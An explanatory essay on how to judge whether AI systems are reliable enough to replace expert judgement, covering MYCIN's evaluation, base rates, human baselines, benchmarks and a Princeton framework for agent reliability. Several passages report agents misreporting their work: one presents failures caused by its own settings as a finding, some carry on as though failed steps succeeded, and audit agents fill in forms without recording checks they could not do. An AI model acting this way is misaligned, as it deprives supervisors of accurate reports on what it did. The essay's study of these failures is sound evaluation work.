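# When an AI system is reliable enough to replace expert judgement, and who decides

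## The basic concepts of handing an expert's task to an AI system

AI systems now read medical scans, draft legal documents, drive cars and review insurance claims, all of which used to need a trained professional. Somebody has to decide when such a system is reliable enough to replace the person who did the job. That decision depends partly on test results, but also on how much risk people will accept and what happens when the system makes a mistake.

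Medicine has faced the problem for about fifty years. In the early 1970s Edward Shortliffe, a medical student at Stanford who was also working towards a doctorate in computing, began to build MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with severe infections. MYCIN was an expert system, software in which programmers write down what specialists know as if-then rules. It had about 450 rules, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the developers' 1984 book on the project. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection. It looked for rules that could establish the goal and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed, usually in 50 or 60 questions. It then picked the most likely and most dangerous organisms from a list of 120 and chose drugs to cover them.

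### The MYCIN evaluation

*The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, reports that specialists in two early tests approved only about 75% of MYCIN's advice. They knew the advice came from a computer, and some seemed to the developers to judge it more strictly than they would a colleague's. For the third test, the team hid the source of every recommendation. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes the design and results. It is an edited version of an article published in the medical journal JAMA in September 1979.

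A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the same field, a junior doctor and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Some of the results follow.

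| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators approved (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

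The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is better evidence that the program matched specialists than that it outperformed them. The ten cases were also chosen for variety and difficulty, so they cannot show how often MYCIN would make mistakes with ordinary patients.

By the time the article appeared, the team had shelved the program. It had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and from late 1978 it kept the program only for demonstrations and student projects. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly practical reasons. Most doctors were content with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. When the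 shared machine was busy, a consultation could last 30 minutes or even an hour. Two of the project's physicians were leaving, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists had seen design flaws that they preferred to work on in a new system.

Later accounts give more weight to law and ethics. A workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, attributes the failure to legal concerns and the half hour of data entry, while *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality*, a review of digital tools for antibiotic prescribing, cites ethical considerations and the lack of personal computers. The developers discuss liability more narrowly, pointing out in *Major Lessons from This Work* that a doctor who does not understand the alternative treatments may be legally negligent,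 and so needs advice that comes with reasons. Their account is the fullest, and they made the decision, so the practical obstacles probably mattered most, though no ward trial ever tested this.

### Four separate questions

MYCIN's history shows the difference between four questions that are easy to confuse: how well the system performs, what standard it must meet, who applies that standard, and who bears the consequences of errors.

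The 1979 study measured MYCIN's performance only in choosing drugs from a written summary. The developers had at first wanted a majority of experts to approve the program's advice in at least 90% of cases before any clinical use. MYCIN reached 70% in the blinded study, but the best of the Stanford faculty reached 50%, and the developers concluded that 90% may have been unrealistic. The measured performance of people on the same task, known as a human baseline, changed how the developers interpreted the program's score but did not establish what score to require. A hospital could reasonably want a machine to do better than its doctors, or could accept a slightly worse one where no specialist is on call.

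The developers themselves then decided against clinical use because the program was inconvenient, although it had performed well when measured. The question of who would pay for errors never arose in practice. Yu and colleagues listed cost and legal implications among the unanswered questions, and legal responsibility for an AI system's mistakes remains a separate subject.

The developer of an AI system builds it, and the deployer puts it to use. The Stanford team developed MYCIN. A hospital that ran the program on its wards would have been the deployer, but none ever did. Developers usually know most about how a system did in testing, while deployers know the patients, the staff and the other computers it must work with. A deployer may therefore still have a lot to find out about a system that did well in the developer's tests.

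How a deployer uses the system matters as much. In supervised use, a qualified person approves each output before it takes effect. For example, in much of the world a computer writes the report on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and a cardiologist checks and approves it, as Shortliffe (2019) describes in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. In autonomous use, the output takes effect without that approval, as when a car drives through traffic with nobody at the wheel. MYCIN's designers intended it for supervised use, in which it gave advice and a doctor wrote the prescription. Under supervision, a bad recommendation does harm only if the supervisor approves it, whereas an autonomous system's errors affect patients directly.

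### What counts as an error

To score a system, testers need a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. Sometimes a good one is available. For example, researchers can evaluate a new blood test for liver disease by comparing its results with liver biopsies from the same patients.

MYCIN's task had no equivalent of the biopsy. Laboratories usually identify the organism eventually, but a doctor has to start treatment before then, and sensible treatment covers several possibilities. If the organism turns out to be a rare bacterium that no expert would have suspected, it is hard to call the prescription wrong. Recovery is no better a guide, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others improve on the wrong drug. The team therefore used expert opinion as its reference standard, accepting that MYCIN would count as correct when it agreed with the experts,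 even if both were mistaken.

Scoring prescriptions by expert judgement rather than by the eventual laboratory result affected the ranking. The lowest-rated faculty specialist prescribed drugs that worked against the organism in all ten cases, while the highest-rated one missed an organism, so laboratory results alone would have reversed their order. The experts' ratings were also inconsistent. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports a further analysis of the data in which any two evaluators disagreed about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten.

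When the reference standard is a yes or no, a test can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is an ill patient whom the test classifies as healthy, and a false positive is a healthy patient whom it classifies as ill. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the test classifies as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it classifies as healthy. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the test gets right, and it does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

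Suppose that 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that 10 of them are ill. The test flags 9 of the 10 and misses one. Of the 990 healthy people it clears 891 and flags the other 99. That makes 108 alarms, of which 9 are true, so a person who gets an alarm has about a one in twelve chance of being ill. The cause is the base rate, the share of people who have the disease to begin with. When healthy people outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, even a small rate of error among the healthy produces more alarms than the disease does. In general, if p is the base rate,

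share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [(sensitivity × p) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

which here comes to 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or 8.3%.

The same test might also be used in a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill. We assume here that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, though in practice they may change with the mix of patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | General screening | Specialist clinic |
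|---|---|---|
| Ill | 10 | 500 |
| True alarms | 9 | 450 |
| False alarms | 99 | 50 |
| Ill patients missed | 1 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8.3% | 90% |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 0.1% | 10% |

The system is 90% accurate in both the clinic and screening, but its results support different decisions. In the clinic, an alarm is strong evidence of illness, but one all-clear in ten is wrong, and sending those patients home unexamined could be disastrous. In screening, an all-clear is very likely to be right, but an alarm is weak evidence on its own. Finding 9 ill people early may justify 99 false alarms if each alarm leads to a cheap second test, but nobody would accept the system if each alarm led automatically to surgery.

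Even a useless test can have high accuracy. In the screening group, a program that declared everyone healthy would miss every ill person but still be right 990 times out of 1,000. Its accuracy would be 99%, well above that of the real test.

Accuracy also doesn't show which error a system tends to make. In the clinic, a test with 99% sensitivity and 81% specificity would miss 5 ill patients and raise 95 false alarms. With the two percentages swapped, it would miss 95 and raise 5 false alarms. Both versions are 90% accurate. Which is better depends on whether the disease or the treatment does more harm, and the test data cannot provide that judgement. The meningitis doctors faced a similar choice. The physicians who had treated the real patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have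 been enough. They had guarded against a missed infection by giving extra drugs, which can have side effects.

The same arithmetic shows why a deployer has to say exactly what it is delegating. A screening service might have a doctor check the 108 alarms and nobody check the other 892 results. It could describe its system as supervised, but that would be true only for the alarms. The system would issue the 892 all-clears autonomously, including the one for the patient it missed.

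### Fit for one use and unfit for another

MYCIN was built for a narrow job, and its weaknesses showed when it was used even slightly outside that job. The developers at first assumed that rules good enough to treat patients would be good enough to teach students, but the rules left out the underlying reasons that a learner needs. The program also relied on a careful and knowledgeable user. When the computer scientist John McCarthy, trying to trip it up, entered a culture of amniotic fluid from a male patient, MYCIN accepted it. A doctor would be unlikely to enter that by accident, but members of the public might well make errors nearly as bad, so a version that was safe for specialists to use could have been unsafe for the public.

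An AI system's reliability also depends on where and when it is used. After MYCIN's first evaluation, critics asked for tests outside Stanford, because prescribing habits and the drugs that bacteria resist vary from region to region. Shortliffe later listed differences in culture and working process between hospitals, and the lack of shared medical terminology, among the reasons why medical AI systems are hard to move from one site to another. Within five years of being shelved, MYCIN's knowledge of antibiotics was badly out of date, even though the program itself had not changed, because a new generation of drugs had altered how doctors treated several common infections.

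Evidence on later systems suggests that how much a program helps depends heavily on the type of task. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (Wyatt, 1999) cites a review of 68 randomised trials of computer programs that advise doctors. Of 45 trials of advice on treatment or prevention, 33 showed clear improvements in clinical practice, compared with only one of the five trials on diagnosis. Five trials are too few to conclude that diagnostic programs don't help, and Wyatt also describes one for abdominal pain, developed in Leeds, that halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery in 12 hospitals.

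Sometimes the obstacle lies outside the decision. Another program in Wyatt's commentary advised on patients who came to an emergency room with chest pain, where delays and mistakes were common. Most of these problems turned out to come from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit, and the program hardly helped.

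## What it means for a system to perform at expert level

MYCIN's developers could say exactly which specialists their program had matched, and on which cases. Claims are often much broader for large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and can attempt almost any written task. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether the newest model from the AI company Anthropic is "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He says it almost is, although it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He adds that his definition leaves out most jobs, where computer work is one task among several.

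For a hospital or law firm, a system performs at expert level if it does at least as well as a specified group of qualified people on the same task, under stated conditions. To check such a claim, a buyer has to know who the people were, how much time and which tools they had, which cases they worked on and how the testers scored the answers.

### Which experts, and under what conditions

Qualified people in the same profession can differ a great deal in their judgements. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 American pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, to read 60 breast biopsies each. Their diagnoses matched those of a panel of three experienced specialists 75% of the time. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer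 but raise the risk of it. Pathologists who read few such cases each week or worked outside academic hospitals disagreed with the panel more often. A program could therefore match the average pathologist in this group and still do worse than a breast specialist.

The right comparison depends on whom the system would replace. Suppose the evaluators in the MYCIN study had approved 45% of a new program's prescriptions. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, so a hospital with one of them on call would do worse by relying on the program. The medical student scored 30%, so the same program could help a ward where a student or a very junior doctor makes the first decision at night. In a place with no doctor, the comparison is with a long wait or no treatment.

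However, it is easy to misjudge how well the person actually available would perform. A junior doctor can examine the patient, order another test or telephone a specialist. A study that gives everyone the same written summary removes those options, so it compares the program with a doctor who lacks some of their usual advantages.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what a developer should disclose about a human baseline. This includes how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and describe what it used instead. These requirements would suit medicine or law equally well. Without these details, a claim that a system outperformed doctors could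 mean that it beat four trainees who had ten minutes per case and no reference books.

### When experts supply the correct answers

Experts often set the reference standard as well as the baseline, and their mistakes then distort the scores. Suppose testers score yes-or-no diagnoses against the opinion of one doctor who is right 90% of the time. A perfect system disagrees with that doctor in the 10% of cases the doctor gets wrong, so it scores 90%.

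| System | Answers that are truly correct | Score against the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| As accurate as the doctor, with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| Copies the doctor, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |

The 82% in the second row is the sum of two parts. The system and the doctor are both right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), and both wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), where their answers also match. More generally, if the system is right with probability a, the doctor with probability r, and their mistakes are unrelated,

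expected score = (a × r) + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

The copying system in the third row gets the highest score even though it is less accurate than the perfect system. Developers can accidentally build a copying system if they train it on diagnoses from the same doctors who later grade it.

A panel can be more accurate than a single doctor. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. In practice their mistakes overlap, because a difficult case tends to mislead all three. The three specialists on Elmore's panel first read the biopsies separately, and they all gave the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases. Their individual first readings matched the verdicts they later agreed on together 90% of the time, so a program that also matches 90% of those verdicts should not fail for it.

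*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), written at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says that anyone who sets a reference standard must take this variation between readers into account. One simple way is to report how often the experts agree with one another alongside how often the system agrees with them. If two doctors agree with each other in 82% of cases and a system agrees with each of them in 82%, the system's rate is no sign that it is worse than the doctors. When only the system's agreement rate is reported, as with the AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah, it is hard to interpret.

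### How much worse still counts as equal

No trial measures the difference between a system and its human baseline exactly, so "at least as good" needs a statistical definition. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance the largest loss of performance they would accept, called the margin. They then check whether the results rule out a larger loss.

Suppose radiologists find 90% of cancers, a system finds 88%, and the margin is 5 percentage points. If the radiologists and the system read scans from separate groups of 500 patients with cancer, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 5.9 points worse to 1.9 points better. The system fails because a loss of more than 5 points is possible. With 2,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from 3.9 points worse to slightly worse. The system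 now passes, even though the data also show that it finds fewer cancers than the radiologists.

"Non-inferior" therefore means "not worse by more than the researchers agreed to accept", so a reader has to look up the margin they chose. A margin of 5 points allows for up to 50 extra missed cancers among every 1,000 patients with cancer. With a margin of 10 points, the smaller trial would have succeeded too. Researchers can use statistics to calculate how many patients a given margin requires, but the margin itself depends on how bad a missed cancer is and on what patients gain in return, such as a faster or cheaper result.

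Small losses can also add up. If each new system only has to come within 5 points of the one before, three successive systems could each lose 4 points and pass, leaving the third 12 points below the radiologists. Comparing every new system with the original human baseline prevents this.

### Exam questions

The cheapest way to test a model is to give it questions with fixed answers. A common medical example is MedQA, which uses multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. Garcia and colleagues describe two problems with such tests. Models that did well on MedQA struggled in a later test that had more complex clinical scenarios and was built like medical students' practical exams. The test questions may also have been in the models' training data. When researchers made subtle changes to HumanEval, a widely used programming test, the scores of 51 models fell by an average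 of 39.4%.

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 as a more realistic clinical exam. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message for the model to answer. The marking schemes, written by 262 doctors, contain 48,562 criteria. An answer might earn points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or lose points for recommending a dangerous dose. Another model checks each answer against the criteria, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. OpenAI's o3 model had the highest score at release, with 60%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored 32%, and its successor GPT-5 scored 46% that August.

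Doctors who wrote answers without help from AI scored about 13% on HealthBench, less than a quarter of o3's score. The gap does not reflect medical skill alone, because doctors seldom write long chat replies for a living and a marking scheme with many items rewards long, thorough answers. OpenAI also gave some doctors answers from its models and asked them to improve them. The doctors improved on the answers from the 2024 models, but on average they could not improve on those from the April 2025 models. This comparison is more informative because both sides worked from the same draft, but it still concerns written replies and not the treatment of real patients, for which trials provide better evidence.

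Using a model to grade answers adds another source of error. Garcia and colleagues warn that such graders may give higher scores to longer answers or to their own, and that any mistakes they make carry over into the scores. OpenAI checked its grader against doctors and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports using the grader, but doctors disagree often enough that small differences between models' scores are weak evidence that one model is better.

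### Blind comparisons

Many professional tasks have no answer key. Testers can instead ask an expert to choose between a model's work and a person's without knowing which is which. Garcia and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians used this method to compare reports on 246 chest X-rays, written by radiologists or by Google's Med-PaLM M model.

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, applies the method to 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation then compared the model's work with the professional's, without knowing which was which, and rated the model's as better, as good or worse. At release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons.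 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 85% in April 2026.

The choice of tasks affects what a figure like that means. OpenAI picked occupations from the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because AI's effects are so unevenly spread across the economy. Their own test has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. That makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but a law firm would learn little from an average over either set of fields. It would do better to look at the results for law alone or run a test on its own documents.

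A different set of tasks can produce a very different result. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a client would accept it as at least equally good. When the index began, the best system met this standard in 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

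GPT-5.5, which had won or tied in about 85% of GDPval's comparisons, scored 6.3% on the freelance projects. Both tests use professional work as the human baseline. But GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, while many of the freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional design and take more steps to finish. The model performed at expert level on a large part of the GDPval work but on very little of the freelance work.

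### An employer's standard

Employers usually ask whether they can use a piece of work, and rarely whether it is better than a colleague's. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could produce usable work on tasks drawn from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models tried 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model worked without human help and had its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, so the results do not measure variation between runs.

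*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch scored AI systems' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and according to the paper, Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

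Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre, so whether they performed at expert level on that task depends on whether they are compared with Epoch's contractors or its employees.

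The tasks are few and come from one organisation, so another employer could get quite different results. A system can meet Epoch's standard, however. Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time in a basic chart-making task, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Why winning comparisons is not enough

Suppose a client compares 100 AI reports with human versions and prefers the AI's in 80 cases because they are clearer and more thorough. If 30 of those 80 contain an invented figure, an employer can use at most 50 of them as they stand. The client may not have noticed the invented figures, or may have preferred those reports anyway because the human versions had worse faults. Conversely, plain but correct reports might lose every comparison with an outstanding colleague's and still be good enough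 to send out.

Long tasks make this worse, because one serious fault can spoil work that is otherwise good. If a report has to meet 20 requirements, and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20). The model would score 95% on average, even though almost two in three of its reports would need correcting.

One of Epoch's October tasks shows how a single error can undo a whole piece of work. The task was to run a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who checked the settings would have had to discard that finding, but a reader comparing two write-ups might well have preferred the one with the striking result.

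Work that fails the standard can still save time if a person can find and fix its faults quickly. This supports supervised use but not autonomous use. Another model may be a poor substitute for the human checker, since Hong reports that the models in the November test preferred their own output to better human work.

### Do human baselines import human error?

The best objection to human baselines is that people are often wrong, so a system that only has to match them may repeat their mistakes. In Elmore's study, pathologists gave too mild a diagnosis in 35% of their readings of atypia. A program that matched them could do the same. If hundreds of hospitals bought it, a second opinion from another hospital might come from the same program and contain the same error.

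A baseline of expert performance describes what patients get now, and it doesn't have to be the target. A hospital can measure how often its doctors miss a disease and then require a program to miss it half as often. Without the baseline, the hospital might reject a program for falling short of a standard that its own staff have never met.

This reply works well when the reference standard does not depend on the people in the comparison. In breast cancer screening, for example, researchers can follow women for several years and record who turns out to have cancer. A program can then get credit for finding a tumour that the radiologists missed. If the radiologists' opinions are the reference standard, the same detection counts as a false alarm, and a program that is better than the radiologists appears worse.

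## Why an accurate system can still be unreliable

Most of the tests described so far measure how often a system succeeds on average. A deployer who hands over a job for months also needs to know how consistent the system is and how bad its failures can be. It might complete a task today and fail the same task tomorrow, or fail because a customer worded a request differently. Some systems make only minor mistakes that are easy to spot, while others with the same average success rate occasionally do serious damage.

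In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University propose a way to measure these differences in AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Their framework draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a failure can kill people, and divides reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety is how little harm its failures do.

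### Two agents that are both 80% accurate

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and each succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Agent A always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task, every time. Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference with a measure called outcome consistency. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score for that task is

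(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 when every attempt has the same result and 0 when half of them succeed. For agent A, p is always 1 or 0, so it scores 1. For agent B, p is 0.8, which gives 0.6², or 0.36.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of completing a random task five times running | 80% | 33% |
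| Chance of completing it at least once in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |

Testing would reveal the two tasks that agent A fails, and the deployer could give those to a person. Agent B has no such tasks. But it is the better agent when retrying takes little time or money and the user can recognise a correct result, as with a computer program that either passes its tests or doesn't. The user can then keep trying until agent B succeeds. An agent that issues refunds usually gets only one attempt.

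Two recent models differ in a similar way. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming tasks written by experts, gave each model five attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for Astra, but Astra succeeded all five times on 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 on only 9. On a random task, Opus 5.5 is slightly more likely to succeed on its first attempt. Astra would suit a deployer who can find out which tasks it always completes and delegate only those.

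An outcome consistency score means little without an accuracy figure, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another agent completed 71.1% and scored 0.71.

### Robustness, predictability and safety

To measure robustness, the team divided an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75.

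Predictability depends on how well an agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether the ratings are right on average. The researchers sorted tasks into groups with similar ratings and calculated

calibration = 1 − the sum over all groups of (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

where n is the number of tasks in a group and N is the total. For example, an agent might give 50 tasks a rating of 90% but complete only 70% of them, and give another 50 a rating of 60% and complete exactly 60%. The gap is 0.2 for half the tasks and zero for the rest, so its calibration is 0.9.

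Discrimination measures whether the ratings separate successes from failures. It considers every possible pair of one completed task and one failed task:

discrimination = pairs in which the completed task has the higher rating ÷ all such pairs

Random ratings would score about 0.5 and perfect ones 1. An agent can score very well on calibration but badly on this measure. If it rates every task at 80% and completes 80% of them, its calibration is perfect, but the ratings don't help a reviewer who has time to check only a fifth of its work decide which tasks to check.

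For safety, the team drew up rules for each type of task, such as never refunding more than the customer paid. The score combines how often an agent breaks the rules with how much that matters:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in four, although most deployers would much prefer the second.

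The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. For example, an agent could score 0.90 on each of those three and wipe a customer's records once in every 100 tasks. Including its safety score of 0.99 would raise its average from 0.90 to 0.92. The team reports safety separately and treats it as a limit that good scores elsewhere cannot offset. Proving that such failures are rare takes far more testing than this experiment involved.

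### The Princeton experiment

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench ("tau-bench"). GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and changes bookings in a simulated database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

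Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, adding the typos and abbreviations of real users, and changed the format of dates and other data. They also simulated technical faults, such as a server that fails to respond, in 20% of the agents' calls to their tools. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules.

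Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration got noticeably better. Recent models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Outcome consistency barely improved, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. It generally rose on the airline tasks, but for most models there, keeping only the highest-confidence results worked no better than choosing at random. A deployer can therefore trust a recent model's estimate of how often it will succeed more than its estimate of which tasks it will get right.

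Rewording the instructions often hurt performance more than technical faults did. The result for faults is less reassuring than it looks, because the team's published procedure retries a faulty call up to three times before passing the error to the agent. With the stated probabilities, only about 2% of calls would end in an error (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found much more trouble with tools in a test of 507 business tasks, such as updating an insurance claim. Tool problems accounted for about 80% of failures on average. In many of these, the agent did not recover from an error or a failed search, and sometimes it carried on as though the step had worked.

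Overall reliability has also grown slowly partly because of how it is scored. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. A weak agent can score well for consistency by always failing, and for robustness by doing no worse under stress than it normally does, which leaves a better agent less room to score higher. The results for single measures, such as discrimination, are stronger evidence than the comparison between the overall trends in accuracy and reliability.

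Rabanser and colleagues list other limitations. Their two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do, and the team used only one set of supporting software for each. GPT-4o may have misjudged some violations, and other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. Where possible, the team turned off the setting that makes a model's output vary, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

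The Princeton team has had to correct two problems in its work. An early version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, until four readers pointed out the mistake. Some agents could also reach the GAIA answers, in a file on the test system or in copies online. After fixing both problems and adding newer models, the team reports that the general trend still holds. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

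Engineers often use "reliability" in a stricter sense, to mean the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that any such claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. When the deployer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, the old evidence may no longer apply. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the Princeton scores do not meet this standard. The scores are therefore useful for comparing agents, but a hospital cannot use them to predict how often an agent will fail on its wards.

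### Would a more capable model be reliable anyway?

Two imperfect models can have the same accuracy while one fails on a known set of tasks and the other fails unpredictably, which is a reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy. One objection is that better models will make this redundant, because an agent that completed every task would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully give every task a confidence rating of 100%. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

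The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because improving accuracy eventually limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If attempts are independent, an agent with 80% accuracy has between a 33% and an 80% chance of completing a random task five times in a row, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks. At 99% accuracy, the range is only 95% to 99%.

Newer models still fall well short of that on professional work. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 tasks of the kind junior auditors do, such as checking a company's figures against invoices and bank statements. Each model tried every task eight times. Li and colleagues allowed 20 attempts at each of their business tasks.

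| Model | Test | Average success | Tasks completed in every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Audit, 8 attempts | 69.2% | 44.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Audit, 8 attempts | 65.8% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Business, 20 attempts | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | Business, 20 attempts | 57.4% | 17.6% |

If Opus 5 had failed at random, like agent B, it would have completed almost no tasks 20 times in a row (0.665^20 is about 0.03%). It completed nearly half of them every time, so much of its performance resembles agent A's. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, was closer to agent B, completing 89% of the business tasks at least once but only 11% every time. The two audit results support the Princeton reply, since the models differ by about 3 points in accuracy but 13 points in the share of tasks they always complete.

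Huang and colleagues also found a problem with predictability. When the evidence for a step was missing, agents sometimes filled in the form with whatever information they had, without recording that they could not do the check, so a supervisor might not notice that anything was wrong.

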